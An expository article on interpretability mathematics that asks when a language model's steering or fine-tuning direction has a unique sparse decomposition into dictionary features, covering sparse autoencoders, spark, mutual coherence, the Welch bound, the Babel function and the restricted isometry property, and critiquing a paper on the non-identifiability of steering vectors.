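# When a steering or fine-tuning direction has a unique decomposition into interpretable features

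## Directions, dictionaries and four questions about uniqueness

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a list of numbers for each token at each layer. These lists, called activations, are vectors in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each token has a running vector called the residual stream, which each layer reads and adds its result to. The individual coordinates of this vector need not mean anything. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, point out that the residual stream has no built-in basis, so a concept can lie along any direction that suits the later layers.

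Interpretability researchers therefore spend much of their time on directions, meaning vectors in this activation space. Some directions steer a model's behaviour, and others summarise what a round of training changed. Researchers try to explain such a direction by writing it as a short weighted sum of vectors they can name. They can safely treat that sum as *the* explanation only if no other short sum does equally well.

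### Where the directions come from

A steering vector is a vector that someone adds to a model's activations at run time to change what the model does. The usual recipe is a difference of means. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, followed it for corrigibility, a model's willingness to accept correction. They used 340 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair pose the same multiple-choice question, but one ends with the answer that shows the behaviour and the other with an answer that does not. They read the residual stream at the answer letter, subtracted within each pair and averaged:

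v = (1/|X|) Σ ( a(x, y₊) − a(x, y₋) ), summed over all questions x in X

Here a(x, y) is the activation at one chosen layer when question x ends with answer y, and |X| is the number of questions. Whatever the two prompts share (topic, format, the fact that a question has just ended) largely cancels in the subtraction. Averaging over the questions then reduces the effect of anything specific to one question. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) notes that gradient descent can also learn a steering vector, from as few as one example.

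For a fine-tuning direction, the text stays the same and the model changes. Fine-tuning means training an existing "base" model further, often on narrow data. One runs the same text through the base model and the fine-tuned model, subtracts the activations at one layer, and averages over many texts:

δ = average over texts of ( h_fine-tuned − h_base )

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder and colleagues (2025) did this at the middle layer on 10,000 samples of ordinary text unrelated to the fine-tuning, with a separate average for each of the first five tokens. When they scaled the average up and added it to the fine-tuned model during a chat, the replies drifted towards the fine-tuning data. For example, a model that had learned false facts about baking answered an unrelated request with a "Cake Baking Method". The effect comes partly from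 how narrow the training was, because mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data removed most of it. A broader fine-tune may leave a much weaker direction.

### Features as directions

Breaking a direction into features makes sense only if activations are made of features. Under the linear representation hypothesis, an activation is a weighted sum of fixed directions, one for each feature, where a feature is some property of the input or of the model's computation, such as "mentions tennis". Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, write this as f(x) = z₁(x)a₁ + … + z_M(x)a_M. The vector aᵢ is the direction of feature i, the number zᵢ(x) measures how strongly input x has that feature, and only a few of these numbers are nonzero for any one input. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, distinguish a strong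 version, in which every feature is a direction, from a weak one, in which some are. Some models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which appears to contradict the strong version. This is disputed, because *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) shows that such circles can arise when a network compresses ordinary one-dimensional features. The weak version is nearly impossible to refute and correspondingly uninformative. Decomposing a steering vector requires an assumption between the two, that the features that matter for that vector are directions.

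Superposition is the further idea that a network stores more features than it has dimensions. A space of n dimensions holds at most n mutually perpendicular directions, so the surplus features must overlap. The overlap causes little trouble if few features are active at once. Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, produced the effect in small networks and were cautious about what it implied for large ones. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, gives an example with five directions in a plane, spaced like the corners of a regular pentagon. If two neighbours are both active at strength 1, a readout along one of them returns 1.31 instead of 1, and the excess is interference from the other. High-dimensional spaces have more room, because the number of directions that are almost perpendicular to one another, within any fixed tolerance, grows exponentially with the dimension.

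Uniqueness also fails under superposition, where there are more feature directions than dimensions. With n perpendicular directions in n dimensions, every vector has exactly one decomposition, but adding one more direction gives every vector infinitely many.

### What a sparse autoencoder computes

A trained network does not come with a list of its feature directions, so researchers estimate them from activations. Their main tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites an activation as a long list of mostly zero coefficients and rebuilds the activation from that list. In the common TopK form, which Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, take as their baseline, it consists of two equations:

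z = TopK( W(x − b) )  (encoder)

x̂ = Dz + b  (decoder)

The vector x is the activation, W and D are matrices, and b is an offset. TopK keeps the k largest entries and sets all others to zero. Training adjusts W, D and b until the squared error ‖x − x̂‖² is small over a large body of text. Nelson and colleagues used 768-dimensional activations from Pythia-160M, a small open language model, with 4,096 columns in D and k = 40.

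The columns of D, each scaled to length 1, form the dictionary, and each column is an atom. The list z is the code. Its support is the set of atoms with non-zero coefficients, and a code with at most k non-zero coefficients is k-sparse. The residual is whatever the sum fails to rebuild. Atoms are vectors produced by a training run, so they are distinct from features, which are the properties people hope the atoms represent.

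We can also drop the encoder and keep only the dictionary D. Explaining a direction v then becomes sparse coding, which means finding a code z with at most k non-zero entries that minimizes ‖v − Dz‖. This problem doesn't involve the offset b, and it allows negative coefficients. Negative coefficients matter because, as Mayne and colleagues stress, a vector made by subtraction can contain less of a feature as well as more. Standard SAE encoders, by contrast, return only zero or positive values.

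### Three atoms in a plane

Take two dimensions and three atoms at 120° to each other, an arrangement that Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, use as a worked example:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−1/2, √3/2), d₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2)

These add up to zero. So given any code for a vector, adding the same number t to all three coefficients gives another code for the same vector. Now let v = (3/2, √3/2). One code is (2, 1, 0), because 2d₁ + d₂ = v. The full list is (2 + t, 1 + t, t) for every real t, which is infinitely many codes. No single atom will do, since v is not parallel to any of them. Most values of t use all three atoms, but three values use only two. Suppose, purely for illustration, that people had labelled the atoms "flattery", "medicine" and "caution":

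| t | Code | Sum | Reading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | (2, 1, 0) | 2d₁ + d₂ | much more flattery, more medicine |
| −1 | (1, 0, −1) | d₁ − d₃ | more flattery, less caution |
| −2 | (0, −1, −2) | −d₂ − 2d₃ | less medicine, much less caution |

All three codes are exact and equally sparse, so the choice between them depends on an extra rule rather than on v, and the rules people use select different codes. Requiring nonnegative coefficients, as a standard SAE does, leaves only the code in the top row. Minimising the sum of the absolute coefficients, a popular stand-in for sparsity, selects the middle row, where the sum is 2, compared with 3 for each of the other two.

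An auditor who compares a fine-tuned model with its base wants to report what changed. "More flattery, less caution" is a different finding from "less medicine, much less caution", but if both combinations of features reconstruct the fine-tuning direction equally well, the auditor has to report both or justify choosing one.

The same dictionary can also give a vector a unique sparsest description. Let w = (2, 0), which is 2d₁. Its codes are (2 + t, t, t), which use one atom at t = 0, two at t = −2, and all three at every other value of t. The one-atom description is unique because no other atom lies on the same line as w. Uniqueness therefore depends on both the dictionary and how few of its atoms can represent the vector.

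### Four questions

Does the evidence determine the direction itself? The prompts, the layer and the formula above determine a single vector. But if the evidence is behaviour, such as the model flattering people when the vector is added, other vectors may have the same effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, approximate the effect of a small added vector by a matrix J, which records how much each output score moves when each activation coordinate moves. Under this approximation, two vectors v and v′ have the same effect whenever J(v′ − v) = 0. If J has rank r and the activation space has d dimensions, the vectors that match v form an affine subspace of dimension d − r. Their decompositions need not resemble one another.

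If the direction and the dictionary are both fixed, is the sparse code unique? In the plane, it was unique for w but not for v. For real dictionaries, the answer depends on how strongly the atoms overlap and how many of them the code uses. The classical tests, mutual coherence and the restricted isometry property, quantify this dependence.

Even if a code is unique, we still need to know whether an algorithm can find it, and whether it can do so despite error. Sparse coding is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every case quickly. People use shortcuts instead, and a single pass through an SAE encoder takes the least compute. Measured directions are also never exact. If w shifts slightly, to (2, 0.1), one atom can no longer describe it exactly. Two atoms can, either as about 2.06d₁ + 0.12d₂ or as about 1.94d₁ − 0.12d₃. The large coefficient is nearly the same in both, but the small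 one, which reflects only the error, belongs to a different atom and has the opposite sign.

So far the dictionary has been a given, although it came from a training run with a random starting point. Would retraining give the same dictionary? Nelson and colleagues turn this into a definition. Take two SAEs that someone trained independently on unlimited data from the same source, with encoders f and f′ and dictionaries D and D′. The SAE is nearly identifiable if some reordering and sign-flipping of the atoms, written as a matrix Π, gives

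‖f(x) − Πf′(x)‖ ≤ ε_z for almost every x, and ‖D − D′Πᵀ‖ ≤ ε_D

for small tolerances ε_z and ε_D. The definition asks for agreement in the codes as well as in the atoms, and for good reason. Nelson and colleagues prove that for some dictionaries, any continuous sparse encoder that uses every atom has a rival that reconstructs just as accurately and yet uses different supports on a noticeable share of inputs. The plane shows the same thing in miniature. A thousand training runs could all return d₁, d₂ and d₃, and v would still have three two-atom descriptions.

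### Agreement between runs and recovery of the network's features

Anyone with enough computing power can measure run-to-run agreement. People usually want the stronger result that the atoms match the features the network really uses. Levine asks whether an SAE recovers those features or imposes a new coordinate system that merely makes activations easier to describe.

A procedure that always found the network's own features would produce the same features on every run. If two runs produce different explanations of the same mechanism, at least one of them is wrong.

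Returning the same directions on every run is not sufficient to show that a method has found all the features. Principal component analysis finds the perpendicular directions along which data vary most. Barring ties, it returns the same directions on every run, up to sign. But it returns at most as many directions as there are dimensions, so it cannot find all the features under superposition, where features outnumber dimensions.

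SAEs can agree for equally uninformative reasons. Shi and colleagues describe a type of SAE whose reported stability came from starting every run at the same point. A flaw in the training objective can also affect every run. Shi and colleagues recount a test by Makelov and colleagues on artificial data with exactly two underlying features. In that test, a randomly built dictionary of 1,000 atoms scored better on the combined error and sparsity penalty than the best dictionary of two. There would be no reason to expect independent runs that optimised that score to find the two true features, even if the runs agreed with each other.

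Peng and colleagues prove that if activations are exact sparse sums over a well-behaved dictionary, and if inputs activate its atoms in varied enough combinations, then no other dictionary of the same size and sparsity describes the activations exactly. This result is strong, but it assumes the whole linear representation hypothesis. As they note, the theorem does not prove that such features exist, and one could take a conclusion this strong as evidence against the premise.

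A readable label for an atom is weak evidence that training found the right direction. In experiments by Korznikov and colleagues that Shi and colleagues review, SAEs with some of their weights frozen at random values, or held close to them, scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. Other parts of those SAEs were still trained, so the comparison does not show that training is worthless. Testing whether the network uses a direction requires changing the activation along it and observing how the model's behavior changes.

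## Whether behaviour determines the direction itself

Suppose that adding a vector to a model's activations makes its replies more polite. In *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that this behaviour cannot justify calling the vector the model's politeness direction and looking for the features inside it, because infinitely many other vectors would have had the same effect. They are right if behaviour is measured as it usually is, with a handful of scores. But their proof needs a premise that they do not establish, and their experiments do little to support it.

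### The null-space argument

The argument concerns logits, the scores a model computes for every token in its vocabulary before it picks the next one. Write o(x, v, α) for the logits on prompt x when someone adds v, at strength α, to the activation at one layer. For small additions the logits change almost linearly:

o(x, v, α) ≈ o(x, 0, 0) + α J(x)v

The Jacobian J(x) is the sensitivity matrix J evaluated at prompt x. Its null space is the set of vectors u with J(x)u = 0. For any such u and any number β, J(x)(v + βu) = J(x)v, so adding βu to v doesn't change the linearised logits. Unless u is parallel to v, each value of β gives a different direction. For example, if the logits depended only on the first two of three coordinates, (1, 2, 0) and (1, 2, 50) would have the same effect.

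Venkatesh and Kurapath add an argument from symmetry. Multiplying every activation by an invertible matrix A and the next layer's weights by A⁻¹ leaves the model's computation unchanged but turns the steering vector v into Av. This shows that the coordinates are a convention, but it doesn't give an auditor two candidate vectors, because the auditor has one fixed set of weights, and with those weights Av will generally have a different effect from v. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge this and base their practical case on the null space.

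### Whether any direction is invisible on every prompt

The paper defines two vectors as equivalent if they give the same outputs on every prompt and at every strength. The vector u must therefore lie in the null space of every prompt, and the intersection of these null spaces can be much smaller than any one of them. For example, if one prompt's logits depend only on the first coordinate of a plane and another's only on the second, each prompt has a whole line of vectors that don't change its logits, but only the zero vector leaves both prompts' logits unchanged. Something similar happens in Llama models, which rescale the last layer's activation to a standard size before computing logits, so lengthening that activation has almost no effect. Each prompt therefore has a direction at the last layer that barely changes its logits, but it is the direction of the activation itself, which differs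 from prompt to prompt.

A single Jacobian need not have a null space either. It has one row per vocabulary token and one column per activation coordinate, about 50,000 by 4,000 in the paper's example. A matrix that tall can have full rank and so send only the zero vector to zero. The paper acknowledges this, and its formal assumptions require only that the rank be at least 1. It therefore proves only that if some direction has no effect on the output for any prompt, behaviour cannot identify steering vectors.

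To fill the gap, Venkatesh and Kurapath appeal to low effective rank. They report a rank of 57 for Llama-3.1-8B, whose activations have 4,096 coordinates, and 139 for Qwen2.5-3B, whose activations have 2,048. They estimated these ranks from how activations vary over 200 prompts, not from the Jacobian. Two hundred vectors span at most 200 dimensions, so the estimates had to be low. The directions in which activations vary may also differ from those that affect the outputs, and they say they have not verified that the two match. An earlier version of the paper put the invisible share of a 4,096-dimensional space at 20–25%. The current version puts it at 86–94% across the two models, although the reported ranks imply 93% for Qwen and 99% for Llama.

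Direct measurements suggest that most directions have weak but nonzero effects. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2026) computed exact Jacobians from each layer to the next in three models, on 1,000 text samples. A Jacobian's singular values are the factors by which it stretches inputs in different directions. In Llama 3.1 8B, the ratio of the largest to the smallest was around 100 to 1,000 in the middle layers and about a million in the early ones. A finite ratio means that no singular value is zero, so each layer, and any chain of such layers, passes on every direction to some degree. However, the map through all the layers had an effective rank of only 6.7 out of 4,096. Effective rank measures how much a few singular values dominate the rest, and it can be this low even for a matrix with no null space. The steepest drop in effective rank occurs in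 the early layers, so a vector added halfway through the model avoids part of it.

When some directions affect the logits weakly rather than not at all, the vectors an auditor cannot distinguish from v fill a bounded region around it. If the auditor cannot notice logit changes smaller than ε, v can move by up to about ε/σ along a direction with singular value σ without the auditor noticing. The region is therefore very long in some directions and short in others, whereas an exact null space would make it unbounded. More data also helps when the effects are weak. Venkatesh and Kurapath calculate that the information noisy logits provide about v along a unit vector u is proportional to Σ‖J(xᵢ)u‖², summed over the prompts. If the terms are small, the sum still grows with each prompt and the estimate slowly improves, but adding prompts does not help if every term is zero.

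The paper claims that prompts share their null space because they all "probe the same effective output subspace", but it does not measure this. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, compared Jacobians from the middle to the last layer of four open models, on prompts that ranged from Wikipedia and news to Python code and mathematics. The singular values of the average Jacobian were quite unlike those of the individual Jacobians, so the same small push must have different effects in different contexts. This is evidence against identical Jacobians, but the prompts could still share a null space, because the pushes that have no effect could be the same in every context even if the effects of other pushes vary.

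### Small perturbations and weak effects

Venkatesh and Kurapath built a difference-of-means vector v for each of five traits at a middle layer of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct: formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. They then compared the trait scores of text steered with v and with v + v⊥, where v⊥ is a random vector perpendicular to v. The mean Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the scores, was 0.119 in one model and 0.131 in the other. Both are below 0.2, the level under which an effect is conventionally considered negligible.

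How much this result shows depends on the length of v relative to the random perpendicular vector, which has length 1. The paper does not give the length of v. If v also has length 1, the perturbation turns it by 45°, which would be a serious test. If v has length 10, the turn is under 6°, and similar behaviour would be expected. An earlier version, with three traits, described scaling the perpendicular part until the perturbed vector was about as long as v. By Pythagoras, adding a perpendicular part always makes a vector longer, so this procedure, taken literally, requires a perturbation close to zero.

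A small difference between two steered outputs also means little unless both differ clearly from unsteered output. *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, an abstract of the same work under a previous title, reports that orthogonal perturbations achieve "95–100% of the original steering efficacy", and the three-trait version explains that this includes v⊥ used without v. But the null-space theory predicts that v⊥ alone has no effect. Any roughly linear effects should also average out to zero across random draws, since −v⊥ is as likely to be drawn as v⊥. Random vectors are unlikely to make text more formal, more polite and funnier, each as well as the vector built for the purpose. More likely, the scores, which came from word lists and stylistic features, hardly changed under any of the vectors.

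The paper's logit test avoids the scoring problem, but its results don't fit the null-space account well. The test divides the logit change from adding a v⊥ as long as v by the change from *replacing* v with a random vector of that length. The three-trait version reports ratios from 0.49 to 0.90 and treats values below 1 as support for the null-space account. But replacing v removes v's effect as well as adding a random one, while adding v⊥ only adds a random one. If v alone moves the logits by a and a random vector moves them by b, a linear model gives a ratio of about b/√(a² + b²), which is below 1 regardless of the null space. The reported ratios then imply that a random vector moves the logits roughly 0.6 to 2 times as much as v does. In the current version's figures, the perpendicular vector moves the logits 54% to 105% as much as v does, compared with 0% for a vector in the null space.

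Two more tests leave the same doubt. On new topics and genres, most differences stayed small, but on the original kind of prompt d reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness. The authors attribute this to noisy classifiers for these traits. But noise widens the spread of the scores, and d is divided by that spread, so extra noise should normally make d smaller. They also compared each contrastive vector with one from principal component analysis, and found cosines from −0.54 to +0.32 between vectors they count as behaviourally equivalent. A principal component has no natural sign, which may account for some of the negative values. Otherwise, a vector at −0.54 would have to raise a trait despite pointing partly against the contrastive vector. Weak effects from all the vectors would also explain this result.

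### Equal scores, different features

The conclusion still holds, for a simpler reason. Most auditors compute something like average politeness over a test set, which is a single number, rather than comparing 50,000 logits on every possible prompt. To first order, a direction v changes this number by g·v, where g is the number's gradient. Every vector perpendicular to g therefore leaves the score unchanged to first order, and in Llama's 4,096 dimensions those vectors form a space of at least 4,095 dimensions. With five trait scores, the vectors that leave all five unchanged still form a space of at least 4,091 dimensions. This is true whatever the rank of the Jacobian.

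Different ways of building a steering vector produce different vectors with broadly similar average effects. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* compares seven types of prompt for building them. All seven shifted behaviour as intended on average and none was clearly best, but the vectors often pointed in different directions. The effects were similar only on average, because they varied a great deal between samples and were often the opposite of what was intended.

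Two directions can have the same effect on behaviour but different decompositions, even when each direction's sparse code is unique. Take two perpendicular atoms in a plane, d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0, 1), and suppose politeness rises with the sum of the two coordinates. Steering with d₁ or d₂ then raises politeness equally. Each vector's only code consists of that vector alone, so the two codes share no atoms. If d₁ stands for thanking people and d₂ for hedging, an auditor who happened to extract d₁ will report that politeness consists of thanks. That decomposition describes the vector correctly, but the auditor needs causal tests on the model itself to learn what it relies on when it is polite without steering.

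*On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* lists four assumptions under which a unique direction could be recovered: statistical independence of the underlying traits, sparsity, several environments, and consistency across layers. The current paper is more guarded and says that it has not tested whether independence, sparsity or invariance constraints work. They are of unequal value:

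- Independence removes a real ambiguity. If an activation is v₁z₁ + v₂z₂, with z₁ for formality and z₂ for politeness, one can define a new formality z₁ + az₂ and rewrite the sum with v₂ − av₁ as the politeness direction. Requiring the two traits to vary independently rules out most such mixtures.
- Several environments can help separate what causes a behaviour from what merely accompanies it. By the paper's own account, though, this recovers the traits only up to an invertible transformation, which may still mix them.
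- Layer consistency adds little. The paper expects a vector that is invisible at one layer to become visible at the next. By the chain rule, J at one layer equals J at the next layer times the map between them, so the map always carries an invisible vector to another invisible one.
- Sparsity would mean looking for the sparsest code z whose effect JDz matches Jv, where D is the dictionary. The relevant overlaps are then between the atoms' effects, Jdᵢ, and two perpendicular atoms with nearly the same effect become hard to tell apart.

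### Directions that depend on the recipe and the text

A difference-of-means vector comes from a calculation, not from behaviour, but other reasonable choices of prompts, layer or formula give different vectors. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes two steering vectors, each the average difference between correct and wrong answers over 80 question pairs. The labels meant the same thing in both sets, but the sets differed in the sign of a contrast between the probabilities the model gave to competing groups of answers. The two vectors pointed in opposing directions when projected onto the two main axes of variation. The full vectors may be less opposed than they appear in this projection, because two axes are a small part of the space.

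Even within one set of prompts, the pairs may give different directions. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) measures how closely each pair's difference aligns with the average, and finds that closer alignment is associated with more successful steering. When alignment is low, the average depends heavily on which pairs are included.

The choice of direction also depends on whether it is meant to tell states apart or to change behaviour. *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (2026) compares a mean difference, a rescaled mean difference and a trained linear classifier on Llama-3.1-70B, and scores each for both purposes. The direction that best controlled tool calls was nearly perpendicular to the model's states at the steps where it calls tools. The comparison also includes random vectors of matched length and vectors built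 from shuffled labels, to test whether a direction has more effect than an arbitrary one.

An auditor can measure a fine-tuning direction as the difference between the base and fine-tuned models' activations, instead of inferring it from behaviour. Any part of that difference that has no effect on the outputs is still part of what training changed, so a different vector that steers the same way can't replace it.

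The average difference still depends on the text used. Suppose it is (2, 0) on medical questions and (0, 1) on ordinary web pages. An equal mix gives (1, 0.5), which points mostly along the first coordinate, while a sample with 10% medical questions gives (0.2, 0.9), which points mostly along the second. Collecting more text makes either average more precise but doesn't show which mixture is right. Token position matters for the same reason, because averaging over positions also mixes them in some proportion.

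The layer makes a further difference. Let F and F′ be the same layer in the base and fine-tuned models, and let h and h′ be the activations that enter it. The difference after the layer splits exactly in two:

F′(h′) − F(h) = [F′(h′) − F′(h)] + [F′(h) − F(h)]

The first bracket is the earlier change carried forward, and the second is what this layer's new weights add. An auditor who compares the same two models on the same text one layer later may therefore find features that were absent before, or no longer find some that the layer has cancelled.

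## When a known dictionary allows only one sparse decomposition

Suppose an auditor has chosen a direction v and a dictionary D, and has found a short sum of atoms that equals v. There may be another equally short sum. A few lines of algebra were enough to list every code for the three atoms at 120° in a plane, but an SAE dictionary has thousands of atoms in hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so nobody can list its codes. Mathematicians instead look for properties of D that guarantee no vector has more than one k-sparse code. Below, d is the number of dimensions and m is the number of atoms.

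### Spark

Let z and z′ be two different k-sparse codes for the same vector. Then Dz = Dz′, so D(z − z′) = 0. The difference z − z′ has at most 2k non-zero entries, so a weighted sum of at most 2k atoms equals zero, with weights that are not all zero. Those atoms are therefore linearly dependent. Conversely, if 2k or fewer atoms are linearly dependent, moving half the terms of such a sum to the other side of the equation gives two different k-sparse codes for one vector.

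The spark of a dictionary is the smallest number of its atoms that are linearly dependent. By the argument above, all k-sparse codes are unique exactly when spark(D) > 2k. In the plane, no two of the three atoms are parallel but all three add up to zero, so the spark is 3 and the condition holds only for k = 1. Lu (2026), in *A First Course in Sparse Optimization*, gives a version for a single code. If a code uses fewer than spark(D)/2 atoms, every other code for the same vector uses more, so an auditor who finds such a code can stop searching.

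Any d + 1 vectors in d dimensions are linearly dependent, so the spark is at most d + 1. Lu notes that a dictionary with random entries reaches this maximum with probability one. In 768 dimensions the spark is then 769, so every code with up to 384 atoms is unique. SAEs use far fewer atoms than that per input.

This is less reassuring than it sounds. A trained dictionary may well have a large spark, because almost any small change to the atoms destroys an exact linear relation among a few of them. But two atoms a hundredth of a degree apart are also linearly independent, so the spark doesn't distinguish them from two perpendicular atoms. In practice, an auditor could swap one of the nearly parallel atoms for the other without noticing any difference in the sum.

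The spark is also very hard to compute. Uniqueness at k = 40 requires a spark above 80, and confirming this means ruling out a linear dependency in every set of 80 atoms. A dictionary of 4,096 atoms has roughly 10¹⁷⁰ such sets.

*Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) reports that if a TopK SAE has exact sparsity and zero reconstruction error, it satisfies a "round-trip condition" that implies spark(D) > 2k. But perfect reconstruction of the data is not enough to imply this. If we add an exact copy of one atom to any dictionary and the encoder never uses the copy, the SAE reconstructs as well as before, but the spark is now 2. To rule this out, the round trip has to start from the codes. If the encoder returns z from Dz for *every* k-sparse z, then no two different k-sparse codes can produce the same sum. Requiring this is much stronger than requiring low error on a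 body of text, and it amounts to assuming uniqueness.

### Mutual coherence

The mutual coherence μ is the largest absolute cosine between two different atoms. Since atoms have length 1, μ is the largest |dᵢ·dⱼ| with i ≠ j. It is easy to compute and gives a lower bound on the spark.

Take any dependent set of s atoms, so that c₁d₁ + … + cₛdₛ = 0, and number the atoms so that c₁ has the largest absolute value. The dot product of this equation with d₁ gives

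c₁ = −( c₂ d₂·d₁ + … + cₛ dₛ·d₁ )

Each dot product is at most μ in size, and no coefficient is larger than c₁ in size, so |c₁| ≤ (s − 1)μ|c₁|. Dividing by |c₁| gives s ≥ 1 + 1/μ. The spark is therefore at least 1 + 1/μ, and all k-sparse codes are unique if

k < ½(1 + 1/μ)

In 2003, David Donoho and Michael Elad proved this bound for general dictionaries, as did Rémi Gribonval and Morten Nielsen. Lu points out that the bound can also certify a code found by any method. If an exact code is this sparse, no other exact code is as sparse.

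Some papers omit the factor of ½. *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (Makhzani and Frey, 2014), which proposed keeping only the k largest activations, gives the condition as k ≤ 1 + 1/μ. *Enforcing Orderedness* gives almost the same condition, μ(k − 1) < 1. The three atoms in the plane are a counterexample to both. Their pairwise cosines are all −1/2, so μ = 1/2 and both conditions allow k = 2, but v = (3/2, √3/2) has three different two-atom codes. The condition μ(k − 1) < 1 guarantees only that any k atoms are linearly independent, whereas uniqueness requires any 2k atoms to be independent. The correct bound gives k < 1.5, which matches the limit from the spark.

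### How low coherence can go

With more atoms than dimensions, μ cannot be zero. The Welch bound gives the lowest value that any arrangement can reach:

μ ≥ √( (m − d) / (d(m − 1)) )

The proof starts from the m × m table of dot products between atoms. This table has at most d non-zero eigenvalues, which add up to m because every atom has length 1. The sum of their squares is smallest when they all equal m/d, so the squared entries of the table add up to at least m²/d. The diagonal contributes m to that sum, so the other m(m − 1) entries have a mean square of at least (m − d)/(d(m − 1)). The largest of these squared entries is at least that mean. Equality requires all pairs of atoms to have the same absolute cosine, as the three atoms in the plane do.

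Putting the Welch bound into the coherence condition gives a ceiling on k for each shape of dictionary:

| Dimensions | Atoms | Lowest possible μ | Largest k that coherence can guarantee |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 768 | 4,096 | 0.0325 | 15 |
| 2,304 | 16,384 | 0.0193 | 26 |
| 2,304 | 65,536 | 0.0205 | 24 |

Nelson and colleagues trained an SAE of the shape in the first row at k = 40. No training method could make an SAE of this shape pass the coherence test at that sparsity, because the test requires μ below 1/79. When atoms far outnumber dimensions, the Welch bound is close to 1/√d, so μ can be that low only with more than 6,000 dimensions. The largest k that can pass the test is about √d/2, so quadrupling the dimensions only doubles it. Adding atoms makes little further difference, as the last two rows show.

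The 2,304 dimensions in those rows are the width of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. A real dictionary of either shape can fall far below its ceiling. One reported pair of SAE atoms has a cosine of −0.82, so μ is at least 0.82 in any dictionary that contains it. The guarantee covers only k = 1 whenever μ is 1/3 or more.

### What high coherence leaves open

The coherence condition is sufficient for uniqueness but not necessary, so a dictionary that fails it may still have unique codes. For example, a dictionary could consist of 2,304 perpendicular atoms and one more, a, whose cosine with d₁ is −0.82. If the rest of a lies entirely along d₂, then a = −0.82d₁ + 0.57d₂, so these three atoms are linearly dependent and only one-atom codes are guaranteed to be unique. If the rest is instead spread equally over a hundred other atoms, the coherence is still 0.82, but the smallest dependent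 set has 102 members and every code with up to 50 atoms is unique.

The coherence bound and the spark also give very different limits for full-size random dictionaries. With 4,096 random atoms in 768 dimensions, the largest cosine among the roughly 8.4 million pairs is typically about 0.19. The coherence bound therefore guarantees uniqueness for k up to 3, while the spark guarantees it up to 384. In *DB-KSVD*, Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2026) apply the coherence condition to language model activations and call it a "blunt instrument" because it depends only on the pair with the largest cosine.

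An encoder can find the right support even when the dictionary is coherent, for example if the data never activate the overlapping atoms together. Makhzani and Frey prove that a single encoder pass finds the right support if kμ is at most half the ratio of the smallest to the largest active coefficient. They then mistakenly infer that the dictionary must be "sufficiently incoherent" because the encoder does find the support once training has converged.

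### The Babel function

*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that μ can be misleadingly high when one cosine is large and most are small. The Babel function μ₁(r), or cumulative coherence, accounts for the other cosines. Each atom has a total, the sum of its r largest absolute cosines with other atoms, and μ₁(r) is the largest such total in the dictionary. It equals μ at r = 1 and is never more than rμ.

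The earlier proof works here with one change. If 2k atoms are linearly dependent, the absolute cosines between the atom with the largest coefficient and the other 2k − 1 atoms add up to at least 1. So all k-sparse codes are unique if μ₁(2k − 1) < 1.

Suppose one pair of atoms has a cosine of −0.82 and all other cosines have magnitude 0.02, about as low as they can be in 2,304 dimensions. Then μ₁(r) = 0.82 + 0.02(r − 1), and the condition holds up to k = 5, compared with k = 1 from coherence alone. With 0.3 in place of 0.82, it holds up to k = 18, compared with k = 2. Lu's version of the condition, μ₁(k) + μ₁(k − 1) < 1, is stricter because it counts the large cosine twice. With the −0.82 pair, it holds only up to k = 1.

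The Babel function cannot raise the limits in the table. Lu proves that μ₁(r) is at least r times the Welch bound for r below about √m, which gives the same limits of 15, 26 and 24 at the sizes above. The function is useful for showing how much of a poor coherence score comes from a few pairs.

### The restricted isometry property

All the conditions so far concern whether a sparse combination of atoms can equal zero. Emmanuel Candès and Terence Tao introduced a condition in 2005 that also limits how close to zero it can come. A dictionary has the restricted isometry property (RIP) of order s with constant δ if

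(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖² for every s-sparse code z

In other words, D nearly preserves the length of sparse codes. The constant δₛ is the smallest that works at order s. Two different k-sparse codes differ by a vector with at most 2k non-zero entries, so if δ₂ₖ < 1, their sums must differ. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) describes the requirement as a dictionary that does not collapse sparse codes onto each other. A smaller δ₂ₖ guarantees a larger distance between the sums of two distinct codes, which helps when v is known only approximately.

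In the plane, any two of the three atoms satisfy the inequality with δ₂ = 1/2, but this guarantees uniqueness only for one-atom codes. A guarantee for two-atom codes requires order 4, and the condition already fails at order 3, where δ₃ = 1 because the three atoms sum to zero.

RIP can hold at values of k far above those the coherence bound covers. Levine gives the standard result that a random dictionary satisfies RIP with high probability once d is at least a constant times k log(m/k). So k can grow roughly like d/log(m/k), whereas the coherence limit on k grows like √d. For 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions and k near 40, d/log(m/k) is about 166, using natural logarithms and leaving out the constant.

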